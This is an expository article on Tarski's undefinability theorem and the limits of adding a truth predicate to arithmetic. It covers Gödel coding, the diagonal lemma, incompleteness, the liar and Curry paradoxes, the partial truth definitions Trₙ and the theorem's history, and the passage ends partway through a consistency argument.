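# Tarski's undefinability theorem and the limits of adding a truth predicate to a formal theory

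## How can a theory about numbers talk about its own sentences?

In the early 1930s, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved his undefinability theorem, which states that if a formal language is rich enough to describe its own sentences, then no formula of that language holds of exactly the true ones. Arithmetic is the standard case. With addition and multiplication one can define the prime numbers, the well-formed formulas, and even the sentences that follow from a given list of axioms, but not the truths of arithmetic. Logicians who want to reason about truth therefore add it to a theory as a new symbol with its own axioms, and much of the subject concerns which axioms are safe and what they make it possible to prove. The theorem also matters in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners, because a reasoner that relies on a formal theory meets the same limit when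 it reasons about its own beliefs or about another reasoner that relies on the same theory.

All of this assumes that a theory about numbers can also be about sentences. That seems odd, since the language of arithmetic has symbols for zero and plus but none for "sentence" or "proof".

### Languages, theories and proofs

A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with rules for combining them. The language of arithmetic has 0, S for "the successor of" (plus one), +, ×, =, variables, and the logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if, then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). The formula ∃y(x = y + y) has a free variable, x, so it expresses a condition that some numbers meet and others don't. A sentence has no free variables. An example is ∀x∃y(x = y + y), which means that every number is even and is therefore false. The numeral for a number n, written n̄, is 0 with n copies of S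 in front.

A theory is a set of axioms in such a language. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom (of logic or of the theory) or follows from earlier formulas by a rule such as modus ponens, which gives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. "T proves φ" means that some proof from T's axioms ends in φ.

Very little arithmetic suffices for what follows. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has these axioms, which hold for all x and y:

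1. Sx ≠ 0
2. Sx = Sy → x = y
3. x + 0 = x
4. x + Sy = S(x + y)
5. x × 0 = 0
6. x × Sy = (x × y) + x
7. x ≠ 0 → ∃y(x = Sy)

To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, take S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) from axiom 4 and S0 + 0 = S0 from axiom 3, and conclude S0 + S0 = SS0. In this way Q settles every equation between particular numbers. It is poor at generalities. As Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, points out, Q proves n̄ + m̄ = m̄ + n̄ for each n and m, yet does not prove ∀x∀y(x + y = y + x). Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, repairs this with induction. For every formula A(x) it has the axiom

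A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx)) → ∀xA(x).

Axiom 7 then becomes redundant.

The remark that Q does not prove the commutative law is an English sentence about a theory, with some notation mixed in, and not a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians call the language under study the object language and the language in which they discuss it the metalanguage. SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 is a sentence of the object language about numbers, while "that sentence has thirteen symbols" is a sentence of the metalanguage about a string. The "each" in "for each n, Q proves…" is a word of the metalanguage, whereas ∀ is a symbol of the object language, and many mistakes in this area come from confusing the two.

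### True is not the same as provable

The standard model of arithmetic is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with S, + and × read in the usual way. An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds in this model. It is provable from a given set of axioms if it has a proof from them, which is a finite list of formulas. Changing the axioms can change which sentences are provable, but not which are true. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Q and PA are both sound, but a sound theory may still leave any number of true sentences unproved.

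Q does not prove ∀x(x ≠ Sx), the statement that no number is its own successor. A model of a theory is any structure in which all of the theory's axioms hold. By the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in 1929, a theory proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models, so a single model in which a sentence fails is enough to show that the theory does not prove it. Heck builds such a model of Q by adding one extra object, Augustus Caesar, to the natural numbers. Caesar is his own successor, and any sum or product that involves him equals Caesar, except that Caesar times 0 is 0. All of Q's axioms hold in this structure. In particular, Caesar's successor is not 0, nothing else has Caesar as its successor, and axiom 7 holds of him because he is the successor of himself. But x ≠ Sx fails for Caesar.

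A model with elements other than 0, S0, SS0, and so on is nonstandard. Induction rules out any model of PA in which an element is its own successor. Axiom 1 gives 0 ≠ S0, and axiom 2 gives Sx ≠ SSx whenever x ≠ Sx, so PA proves ∀x(x ≠ Sx) by induction. But induction does not rule out all extra elements, as Gödel's theorems will show.

Suppose we add ∃x(x = Sx) to Q as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent, because Caesar's model satisfies it. It also proves 0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0, and so on for every numeral. So it proves of each particular number that it differs from its successor, and also proves that some number equals its successor. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. No contradiction follows, because a proof has only finitely many lines and can't cover every numeral. But the standard model is not a model of this theory, so at least one of its axioms is false of the ordinary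 numbers.

### Turning sentences into numbers

Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, assigned a number to every symbol, every string of symbols and every list of strings. He could then prove theorems about formulas by working with their numbers. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in his introduction to the 1962 English translation, compared this to Descartes's use of coordinates to prove theorems about points by working with pairs of numbers. The choice of code hardly matters, as long as a mechanical procedure can convert expressions to numbers and back.

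One common scheme appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*. With S for the successor sign and x for the first variable, it runs:

| 0 | S | + | × | = | ( | ) | → | ¬ | ∀ | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

To code the sentence 0 = 0, replace its symbols by their numbers, which gives 1, 5, 1. Raise the first three primes to those powers and multiply: 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430. To decode, factor 2430. A number has only one factorization into primes, so the exponents 1, 5, 1 come back, and with them the sentence. This is the sentence's Gödel number. The notation ⌜0 = 0⌝ stands for the numeral of that number, 0 with 2430 copies of S in front, and so gives the object language a name for one of its own sentences. (Heck reads the symbols as hexadecimal digits instead, and under that scheme the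 same sentence gets 3067.)

Operations on strings become operations on numbers. The formula x = 0 has the symbol numbers 11, 5, 1 and the code 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5 = 2,488,320. Replacing x with 0 gives the code 2430, so in this case substitution is division by 2¹⁰. Replacing x with S0, which is two symbols long, moves each later symbol to the next prime, so S0 = 0 has the code 2² × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 262,500. The general rule for substitution is more complicated but still mechanical.

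Proof checking can be turned into arithmetic in the same way. A proof is a list of formulas, so its code can be another product of prime powers, with the codes of its lines as exponents. We can test whether a number codes a proof by factoring it and checking each exponent in turn. Each must code either an axiom or a formula ψ that follows by modus ponens, meaning that two earlier exponents code φ and φ → ψ. A finite calculation settles each check. Gödel did this in a series of 46 definitions, which starts with divisibility and the primes, goes on to define "formula", "substitution" and "axiom", and reaches "x is a proof of y" as number 45.

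This coding uses powers, but the language of arithmetic has only addition and multiplication. Gödel got around this by storing a sequence as the remainders from several divisions. For example, the pair 1331 and 6 encodes 1, 5, 1, the symbol numbers of 0 = 0. These are the remainders when 1331 is divided by 1 + 6, 1 + 2·6 and 1 + 3·6, that is, by 7, 13 and 19. He showed that every finite sequence has a pair that encodes it this way. The remainder on dividing x by y can be defined using only + and ×, so everything he built from sequences, including exponentiation, can be too.

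The language can define these relations, but the theory must also be able to prove facts about them. For every relation that an algorithm can decide, there is a formula R such that even Q proves R(n̄, m̄) whenever the relation holds of n and m, and proves ¬R(n̄, m̄) whenever it doesn't. Logicians say that R represents the relation. Every theory that contains Q, including PA, proves the same sentences.

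### A formula for "provable"

Let T be a theory that contains Q and whose axioms an algorithm can recognize. Then an algorithm can also decide whether y codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x, and some formula Prf(y, x) represents that relation. Put "there is" in front and the result is the provability predicate of T:

Prov(x) := ∃y Prf(y, x).

The sentence Prov(⌜φ⌝), usually abbreviated □φ, is about numbers. It means that some number has a certain complicated arithmetical property, and it is true exactly when T proves φ.

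Moving from Prf to Prov loses the guarantee of a decision procedure. One can check whether a given number codes a proof of φ, but a search for such a number may never end. In Gödel's chain of definitions, "provable" is the only notion for which he does not claim a decision procedure. If φ has a proof, T can verify it and so proves □φ, but if φ has none, nothing guarantees that T proves ¬□φ.

For PA and stronger theories, with the usual way of writing out Prf, the provability predicate obeys three laws, the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions:

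- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The second condition is modus ponens in arithmetical form. Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one gets a proof of ψ by joining the two lists and adding ψ at the end. Q is too weak to prove that two lists can always be joined, so this part of the theory needs more than Q. The third condition is the first condition, proved inside T. The details are so tedious that, as Heck remarks, one almost never sees them in full.

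### The diagonal lemma

So far the theory can describe sentences in general. The diagonal lemma supplies sentences that describe themselves, or nearly so. It states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence σ such that

T proves σ ↔ A(⌜σ⌝).

The proof uses one operation on codes. If n is the code of a formula with the free variable x, let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results when one puts the numeral n̄ in for x in that very formula. The formula x = 0, for instance, has the code 2,488,320, so d(2,488,320) is the code of the sentence "SS…S0 = 0" with 2,488,320 copies of S, a false sentence to the effect that 2,488,320 is zero. Anyone can compute d by decoding, substituting and coding again. Suppose for the moment that the language has a symbol for it. Given A, define

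B(x) := A(d(x)), and then σ := B(⌜B⌝).

Line by line:

1. σ is the sentence B(⌜B⌝), by the choice of σ.
2. B(⌜B⌝) is the sentence A(d(⌜B⌝)), by the definition of B.
3. The value of d at the code of B is the code of B with its own code put in for x. That is the code of B(⌜B⌝), which is the code of σ.
4. Line 3 reports the result of one particular computation, so T proves the equation d(⌜B⌝) = ⌜σ⌝.
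5. Equals may replace equals, so T proves A(d(⌜B⌝)) ↔ A(⌜σ⌝).
6. By lines 1 and 2 the left-hand side is σ itself. So T proves σ ↔ A(⌜σ⌝).

The supposition about d has to be replaced, because terms of arithmetic can name only polynomial functions, and d grows much faster than those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses a formula instead. Let D(x, y) represent the relation "y = d(x)" and define B(x) as ∃y(D(x, y) ∧ A(y)), with σ := B(⌜B⌝) as before. T proves that ⌜σ⌝ is the only y with D(⌜B⌝, y), so it proves that σ holds if and only if A(⌜σ⌝) does. The rest of the argument is unchanged. The logician George Boolos told Heck that one of his graduate students once wrote out a formula of this kind in primitive notation, and it took about six pages.

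The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the lemma gives only a provable equivalence between σ and A(⌜σ⌝), which guarantees that they have the same truth value but not the same meaning. They are different sentences with different codes. People often describe σ as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property A, which is a useful way to remember the lemma but claims too much. The construction isn't circular either. σ describes a sentence by a recipe (take this formula, put in this numeral), and the recipe then turns out to yield σ, "in some way by accident", as Gödel put it in a footnote.

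### Gödel's two incompleteness theorems

When A is "not provable in T", the lemma gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by the first derivability condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. If T proved ¬G, it would prove □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. But if T is consistent, G has no proof, so T would also prove of each particular number that it does not code one. This combination is called ω-inconsistency, and a theory without it is ω-consistent. The first incompleteness theorem follows. If T contains Q and an algorithm can recognize its axioms, then T does not prove G if T is consistent, and does not prove ¬G if T is ω-consistent. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more intricate sentence that T can neither prove nor disprove as long as T is consistent. As Gödel noted, G closely resembles the liar sentence,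 "this sentence is false", but G concerns provability rather than truth.

If T is consistent, then G is true, because G is equivalent to its own unprovability in T and T cannot prove it. Other theories can prove G. Adding G to T as an axiom, for example, gives a larger theory that proves G but has a Gödel sentence of its own. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom gives a theory called true arithmetic, which decides every sentence. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply to it because no algorithm can recognize its axioms.

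The second theorem concerns the sentence ¬□(0 = S0), written Con(T), which expresses that T does not prove 0 = 1. If T is consistent and satisfies the derivability conditions, as PA does, then T does not prove Con(T). The first half of the argument about G can be formalized in T, so T proves Con(T) → G. A proof of Con(T) would therefore yield a proof of G, which a consistent T cannot prove. Such a theory also cannot prove ¬□φ for any sentence φ, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and so Con(T) would follow from ¬□φ. Löb's theorem, which matters for agents that reason about their own beliefs, sharpens this result. The second theorem limits only proofs within T, and other theories do prove that PA is consistent.

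PA does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation, ¬Con(PA), to PA gives a consistent theory. This theory proves that there is a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. It also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof, so it is ω-inconsistent in the same way as Q with Caesar's axiom. By the completeness theorem it has a model, which is also a model of PA. Some element of that model satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". No numeral names this element, and it is greater than all of 0, 1, 2 and the rest. Induction therefore rules out Caesar but not elements like this one.

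## Why can no such theory define truth for its own language?

The diagonal lemma holds for every formula A(x), and Gödel applied it to "x is not provable". If arithmetic had a formula for "x is true", applying the lemma to its negation would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, as in the liar paradox. Tarski used this contradiction to prove that arithmetic has no such formula.

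### The liar and the T-sentences

Historians usually credit the liar paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Tarski (1969), in *Truth and Proof*, used a version by Jan Łukasiewicz, one of his teachers in Warsaw. The article appeared in the June 1969 issue of Scientific American. The only sentence in red on page 65 of that issue, s, states that the sentence in red on page 65 of that issue is false. If s is true, then the red sentence, which is s itself, is false. If s is false, then the red sentence is not false, so s is true.

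Self-reference alone does no harm. "This sentence contains four words", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), is simply false. The contradiction about s also needs the premise that s is true if and only if the red sentence is false, which is an instance of a general pattern:

"p" is true if and only if p.

Tarski's standard instance is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. He called each instance a partial definition of truth, because it fixes what "true" means for one sentence. It doesn't tell anyone whether snow is white. In arithmetic, with a formula True(x) as the candidate for "x is true", the instances take the form

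True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ,

and logicians call them T-sentences. The T-sentence for 0 = S0 is True(⌜0 = S0⌝) ↔ 0 = S0, and it holds if True does not apply to the code of that false equation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), a definition of truth is adequate under Tarski's Convention T if the theory containing it proves every T-sentence for the language in question and proves that only sentences of that language are true. If the theory is sound, such a definition picks out exactly the true sentences, because by the T-sentence for each sentence φ, True applies to φ if and only if φ holds.

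A truth definition for a language with finitely many sentences can easily pass the test. Tarski imagined a language with exactly 1,000 sentences, s₁ to s₁₀₀₀, none of which contains the word "true". His definition is a list: x is true if and only if either s₁, and x is "s₁"; or s₂, and x is "s₂"; and so on. Every T-sentence follows. But the definition contains all 1,000 sentences as proper parts, so it can't be one of them and belongs to a larger language. Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, and a formula can't be infinitely long, so a truth definition for arithmetic would have to imply every T-sentence without listing them all.

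### The theorem in two forms

**Semantic form.** In the standard model, no arithmetical formula True(x) holds of exactly the codes of the sentences true in that model.

The syntactic form of Tarski's theorem applies to any consistent theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q). For every formula True(x) of T's language, there is a sentence φ of that language for which T does not prove True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

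The semantic form of the theorem is about which sets of numbers the language can define, regardless of axioms. The syntactic form is about what a theory can prove and does not refer to the standard model, so it covers consistent theories with false axioms, such as PA together with ¬Con(PA), and theories whose language has more symbols than that of arithmetic.

The syntactic form has the shorter proof.

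1. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula ¬True(x), gives a sentence λ such that T proves λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝). This is the liar sentence for True.
2. Suppose that T proves every T-sentence. Then it proves the one for λ, which is True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ.
3. From lines 1 and 2, T proves True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝).
4. No sentence is equivalent to its own negation, so T is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

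Line 1 implies a stronger result than the theorem, namely that for every candidate truth definition, T refutes at least one T-sentence. Since T proves that λ is equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), it also proves that λ is not equivalent to True(⌜λ⌝), which is the negation of the T-sentence for λ.

For the semantic form, take any arithmetical formula True(x).

1. By the diagonal lemma, Q proves λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝) for some sentence λ.
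2. Q is sound, so this equivalence holds in the standard model.
3. If λ is true, then True(⌜λ⌝) is false, and the formula misses a true sentence.
4. If λ is false, then True(⌜λ⌝) is true, and the formula applies to a false sentence.

Either way True(x) fails to define truth.

A small candidate shows how this happens. Let True₂(x) be the formula

(x = ⌜0 = 0⌝ ∧ 0 = 0) ∨ (x = ⌜S0 = 0⌝ ∧ S0 = 0).

Q proves the T-sentences for both of the listed equations. The liar sentence for True₂, λ₂, is much longer than either equation and so has a different code. Q therefore proves ¬True₂(⌜λ₂⌝), and with it λ₂. So λ₂ is true, but True₂ does not apply to it. One can add λ₂ to the list, but the resulting formula has its own liar sentence.

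Tarski's original Theorem I has two parts. Part (a), the stronger, is that one can derive the negation of a T-sentence from any proposed definition. Part (b), which follows from it, is that no definition in a consistent theory passes Convention T. Gómez Torrente (2001), in *Notas sobre el "Wahrheitsbegriff", II*, points out that most recent presentations give only (b), which by itself doesn't rule out a formula that applies to exactly the true sentences even though the theory can't prove every T-sentence for it. Part (a) rules this out for a sound theory. Everything such a theory proves is true, so if it refutes the T-sentence for a sentence λ, the formula is wrong about λ.

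The syntactic form also implies the semantic one if we take T to be true arithmetic. If some formula defined truth, all its T-sentences would be true and would therefore be axioms of true arithmetic. But true arithmetic is consistent and contains Q, so the syntactic form rules out such a formula.

### Truth and provability

Tarski's theorem leads quickly to a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let T be a sound theory in the language of arithmetic that contains Q and whose axioms an algorithm can recognize. The formula Prov(x) defines the set of sentences that T proves. No formula defines the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. Since everything T proves is true, there must be true sentences that T does not prove. Tarski presented incompleteness this way in a 1969 article, which Corcoran (2005) recommends in *Gödel's Explanation of Incompleteness* as one of the clearest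 accounts of Gödel's theorem.

This argument assumes that T is sound, whereas Gödel's proof needed only ω-consistency and Rosser's only consistency. But its condition on the axioms is weaker. Prov(x) exists as long as some arithmetical formula defines the set of axioms, even if no algorithm can recognize them. So no arithmetically definable set of true axioms proves every truth of arithmetic. True arithmetic does prove them all, so no arithmetical formula defines its axioms.

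Comparing the two sets shows only that an unprovable truth exists, while part (a) of Tarski's theorem produces one. If we take Prov(x) as a candidate truth definition, its liar sentence is Gödel's sentence G. T proves G ↔ ¬□G, so it refutes □G ↔ G. G is therefore either provable and false or true and unprovable, and soundness rules out the first. Gómez Torrente finds a version of this argument in the postscript that Tarski added to his monograph in 1935.

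"This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction because the T-sentence lets us infer True(⌜λ⌝) from λ and λ from True(⌜λ⌝). "This sentence is not provable" does not, because neither inference is a general law for provability. The conditional φ → □φ is false when φ is a true sentence without a proof, and the first derivability condition only covers sentences that T has already proved. The converse, □φ → φ, is true for every φ if T is sound, but T cannot always prove it. When φ is 0 = S0, for example, the
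 converse amounts to Con(T), so Gödel's second theorem applies. We can therefore conclude that G is true from the assumption that it has no proof, but we cannot then infer that G has a proof, so no contradiction follows.

### Which assumptions does the proof need?

The diagonal lemma requires a language that can describe its own syntax, including the substitution of a numeral for a variable. Without that, a language can contain its own truth predicate. Consider a language with some basic sentences, the signs ¬ and →, and a predicate True that attaches only to a sentence in quotation marks. A quotation is longer than the sentence inside it, so no sentence can contain its own name. We can therefore assign truth values to sentences in order of length, giving True"φ" the value φ already has. Every T-sentence then holds, but the language can't express generalizations about its sentences, such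 as "everything on this list is true".

Truth can remain undefinable even when a theory can't code its own syntax. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every sentence of the elementary algebra of the real numbers, and in that theory, as in elementary geometry, the provable sentences are exactly the true ones. Yet if whole numbers serve as codes, the language still can't define its own truths. Each formula with one free variable defines a set of finitely many points and intervals, and no such set can separate the codes of infinitely many truths from those of infinitely many falsehoods. Truth is undefinable here because the language is too weak, not because of the liar paradox.

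The proof also forms the negation of True(x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes classes of sentences in which this is impossible. For each n, Azriel Levy found a formula of set theory in the class Σₙ that defines truth for the sentences of that class. Its negation generally lies outside Σₙ, and so does the liar sentence. Jaakko Hintikka's independence-friendly logic can define its own truth for the same reason.

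But removing the negation sign is not enough if the language keeps "if, then". Curry's paradox uses a sentence κ that is equivalent to "if κ is true, then 0 = S0":

κ ↔ (True(⌜κ⌝) → 0 = S0).

1. Assume True(⌜κ⌝).
2. By the T-sentence for κ, κ follows.
3. By the equivalence, True(⌜κ⌝) → 0 = S0.
4. From lines 1 and 3, 0 = S0.
5. Lines 1 to 4 derive 0 = S0 from True(⌜κ⌝), so True(⌜κ⌝) → 0 = S0 holds without any assumption.
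6. By the equivalence, κ holds, and by its T-sentence so does True(⌜κ⌝).
7. From lines 5 and 6, 0 = S0.

Any other sentence could replace 0 = S0, so a theory with all the T-sentences and the ordinary rules for → proves every sentence.

The liar sentence leads to a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic, which gives up the classical law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false. Suppose λ ↔ ¬λ. Assuming λ gives ¬λ, a contradiction, so ¬λ holds without assuming λ. The equivalence then gives λ, which contradicts ¬λ. A logic has to be weaker still to accommodate λ. One option is to add a third truth value that negation leaves unchanged, so that λ and ¬λ can share it. Another is to restrict how often a proof may use an assumption. The derivation of Curry's paradox, for example, uses the assumption of line 1 twice, for lines 2 and 4.

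Another way to avoid the contradiction is to require fewer T-sentences. For any finite set of sentences, a list like True₂ provides all the T-sentences. Tarski's own solution was to require T-sentences only for a smaller language. This works if True is a new symbol, because the liar sentence then contains that symbol and lies outside the smaller language. It fails if True is a formula of arithmetic, because the liar sentence is then a sentence of arithmetic, and a definition of arithmetical truth has to satisfy its T-sentence too.

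Finally, the syntactic form requires T to be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves all the T-sentences, whatever formula is used as the truth predicate. Tarski noted that this assumption is essential in *Der Wahrheitsbegriff in den formalisierten Sprachen* (1935), the German version of his monograph.

### How far out of reach is arithmetical truth?

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies arithmetical formulas by their quantifiers. The lowest level contains formulas whose quantifiers all have a bound, such as "for all y less than x", so that a finite search settles each case. A Σ₁ formula puts "there is" in front of one of these, and a Π₁ formula puts "for all" in front. A Σ₂ formula has the form "there is … for all …", a Π₂ formula has the form "for all … there is …", and each further alternation adds a level. The provability predicate of PA, ∃y Prf(y, x), is Σ₁, and Con(PA) is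 Π₁. The twin prime conjecture, that for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are both prime, is Π₂.

Every arithmetical formula is equivalent to one at some level of the hierarchy, so every arithmetically definable set belongs to the hierarchy. By Tarski's theorem, the set of true arithmetical sentences is not arithmetically definable, so it lies outside the hierarchy. It lies above every level in the sense that a device that decides whether any given arithmetical sentence is true could be used to decide every set in the hierarchy. For example, to find out whether 17 belongs to the set that A(x) defines, we would put the numeral for 17 into A(x) and use the device to check whether the resulting sentence is true. A device for a set within the hierarchy could not be used to decide truth, because any set that can be computed with the help of an arithmetically definable set is also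 arithmetically definable.

This gives a second proof of the semantic form that doesn't use a liar sentence. If truth were Σₙ for some n, the substitution in the previous paragraph would make every arithmetically definable set Σₙ. But every level of the hierarchy contains sets that are not in the levels below it.

Undefinability differs from undecidability. No algorithm decides which sentences PA proves, but a formula with a single unbounded quantifier defines the set of those sentences.

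### Tarski, Gödel and the date of the theorem

Tarski lectured on the concept of truth in Warsaw and Lviv in late 1930, and Łukasiewicz presented the monograph to the Warsaw Scientific Society on 21 March 1931. The monograph did not yet include the undefinability theorem. Tarski explained in a footnote that he added the theorem and a sketch of its proof when the work was already in press, after reading Gödel's paper on incompleteness. In their place, the earlier text had only conjectures, based partly on his own investigations and partly on a short announcement by Gödel. He credited the method of proof to Gödel. The Polish monograph came out in 1933. The German translation is dated 1935, although the journal volume containing it seems not to have appeared until 1936.

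Tarski stated the theorem for a general theory of classes, not for PA. This theory has variables for individuals, for classes of individuals, for classes of such classes, and so on through every finite level. In 1933 the mathematics in his metalanguage was this same theory. To define truth he would have needed expressions of infinite order, and he wrote that it was not even clear to him what such expressions could mean. Theorem I explained why he had failed. In the postscript to the German version he accepted stronger metalanguages, with transfinite levels or set theory, and observed that truth for the general theory of classes is definable in them. A definition remained impossible in a metalanguage whose order is no higher than that of the object language.

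Gödel had come across the same obstacle earlier, according to Gómez Torrente, who follows Solomon Feferman's reconstruction, based on what Gödel told the logician Hao Wang. In 1930 Gödel wanted to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, on the basis of arithmetic. Analysis, in the form he considered, deals with sets of numbers. He planned to replace each set with an arithmetical formula from a list A₀(x), A₁(x), and so on, and to read "m belongs to set n" as "Aₙ(m) is true". That required an arithmetical formula for truth. He then realized that a diagonal construction could reproduce the liar sentence's self-reference within arithmetic, so there could be no such formula. The theorem he published uses provability, which is definable, in place of truth.

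The formal results of Gödel's 1931 paper do not use the concept of truth. Many years later, in a letter quoted in Cieśliński's *How Tarski defined the undefinable* (2015), Gödel recalled that philosophers of the time had regarded objective mathematical truth with suspicion and "widely rejected [it] as meaningless". Gödel found the theorem first, but Tarski published it first. Gómez Torrente adds that Tarski's proof of part (a) works for any predicate, which makes it almost as general as the diagonal lemma that logicians usually credit to Rudolf Carnap's work of 1934.

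### Common misreadings

The semantic form of the theorem is itself a statement about truth in the standard model, so it makes sense only if that notion does. This counts against some readers' conclusion that the theorem shows truth to be meaningless, or at least unfit for serious use. Tarski argued against the view, which he called nihilistic, that "it is true that" is only a phrase one can delete. He imagined a historian who finds that all the known theorems of an ancient mathematician are true on a certain reading of one term, and who conjectures that the same will hold for any works still undiscovered. The historian can't state this conjecture without the word "true", because nobody knows yet which sentences it covers.

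A language that meets the theorem's assumptions cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but one language can sometimes define truth for another. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, and even Tarski's list of 1,000 sentences defines truth for a small language in a larger one.

Tarski also did not prove that mathematicians can't find out which sentences are true. A definition of truth would not have helped them do that. Under the definition in his example, "the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point" is true if and only if they do meet in one point, and mathematicians need geometry to discover whether they do.

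## How much truth can be defined, from inside or from a stronger theory?

Tarski's theorem shows that no arithmetical formula defines truth for every arithmetical sentence. Some formulas do define truth for large classes of these sentences, and arithmetic has an infinite series of such formulas, each covering a wider class than the one before.

### Truth for sentences without quantifiers

To find out whether the sentence S0 + S0 = SS0 ∧ ¬(0 = S0) is true, one can list its parts, smallest first, and give each a 1 for true or a 0 for false:

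| Part | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S0 + S0 = SS0 | 1 | both sides equal 2 |
| 0 = S0 | 0 | the sides are 0 and 1 |
| ¬(0 = S0) | 1 | 0 = S0 has the value 0 |
| the whole sentence | 1 | both halves have the value 1 |

Call such a list a record, and call it correct if it includes the parts of every sentence on it and follows the obvious rules. An equation gets 1 exactly when its two sides have the same value, ¬φ gets 1 exactly when φ gets 0, and so on for the other connectives. A record is finite, so a number can code it, and an algorithm can check whether it is correct. That gives an arithmetical definition of truth for quantifier-free sentences:

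Tr₀(x) := there is a correct record that gives x the value 1.

Every quantifier-free sentence is listed in some correct record, and no two correct records give the same sentence different values. So the condition "every correct record that lists x gives it the value 1" also defines truth for these sentences, and PA proves that the two definitions are equivalent.

Bounded quantifiers fit the same scheme. *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 7* (2020) uses the example ∃x<3 ∀y<x ψ(x, y), where the only instances of ψ to check are ψ(1, 0), ψ(2, 0) and ψ(2, 1). More bounded quantifiers make the record longer but add no quantifier to Tr₀. Writing this out in arithmetic is laborious. The logician Richard Kaye opens the relevant chapter of his textbook with "This is the chapter that no one wanted to have to write". He takes nineteen pages to reach the definition for bounded formulas, and then a quarter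 of a page to give the definitions for all the higher levels.

### Each new block of quantifiers costs another

An unbounded quantifier doesn't fit into a record. If ∃yθ(y) is false, a record that showed this would have to list θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on without end, and no number codes an infinite list. The quantifier has to go into the definition itself. For Σ₁ sentences, which put "there is" in front of a bounded formula θ, the definition is

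Tr₁(x) := x codes a sentence ∃yθ(y), and there is a number n such that Tr₀(⌜θ(n̄)⌝).

The code ⌜θ(n̄)⌝ can be computed from x and n by substitution. For example, if x codes "there is a y with y × y = 9", then n = 3 meets the condition. With the "there is" version of Tr₀, the definition requires a number n and a record to exist. A single search can cover both, so Tr₁ is itself Σ₁.

A Σ₂ sentence has two alternating blocks. The negation of the twin prime conjecture is an example: there is a y such that no z above y is prime along with z + 2. Here the definition is

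Tr₂(x) := x codes a sentence ∃y∀zθ(y, z), and there is an n such that for every m, Tr₀(⌜θ(n̄, m̄)⌝).

Tr₂ uses the "every record" version of Tr₀, whose quantifier merges with "for every m", so Tr₂ is Σ₂. Continuing in this way gives a Σₙ formula Trₙ for each n, and for each Σₙ sentence φ, PA proves the T-sentence Trₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

No Π₁ formula is equivalent to Tr₁ in PA. If one were, ¬Tr₁ would be equivalent to a Σ₁ formula, and one could choose a liar sentence for Tr₁ that is also Σ₁. PA would then prove the T-sentence for that liar sentence, which would lead to the same contradiction as in Tarski's proof. In fact, the liar sentence for Tr₁ is not Σ₁, and only later definitions in the series cover it.

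### Why the series does not add up to a definition

Every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to a Σₙ sentence for some n, but truth cannot be defined in arithmetic by "there is an n such that Trₙ(x)". The n in Trₙ belongs to the metalanguage, as part of a label for a formula, so an arithmetical formula cannot quantify over it. Tr₁, Tr₂ and Tr₃ are different formulas with more and more quantifiers, and writing out "Tr₁(x) or Tr₂(x) or …" would take an infinitely long formula.

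Referring to the formulas Trₙ by their codes doesn't help either. An algorithm can write out Trₙ given n, so arithmetic has a formula for "y is the code of Trₙ". But a definition of truth that used this formula would also have to state that the formula with code y holds of x, and "holds of" is what the definition was supposed to supply.

### PA proves that its finite parts are consistent

Even a partial truth definition is enough for a consistency proof of a limited kind. The usual reason for believing that PA is consistent, which Weaver (2017), in *The Liar Paradox Is a Real Problem*, sets out, is that its axioms are true, its rules lead from truths only to truths, and 0 = S0 is not true. PA cannot run this argument for all its axioms at once, because it has no truth predicate for them. For any finite set F of its axioms, it can:

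1. Suppose that there is a proof of 0 = S0 from F. Its lines may be far more complicated than the axioms in F. But PA can prove Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, which turns any such proof into one that uses only parts of those axioms and of 0 = S0, with terms put in for variables.
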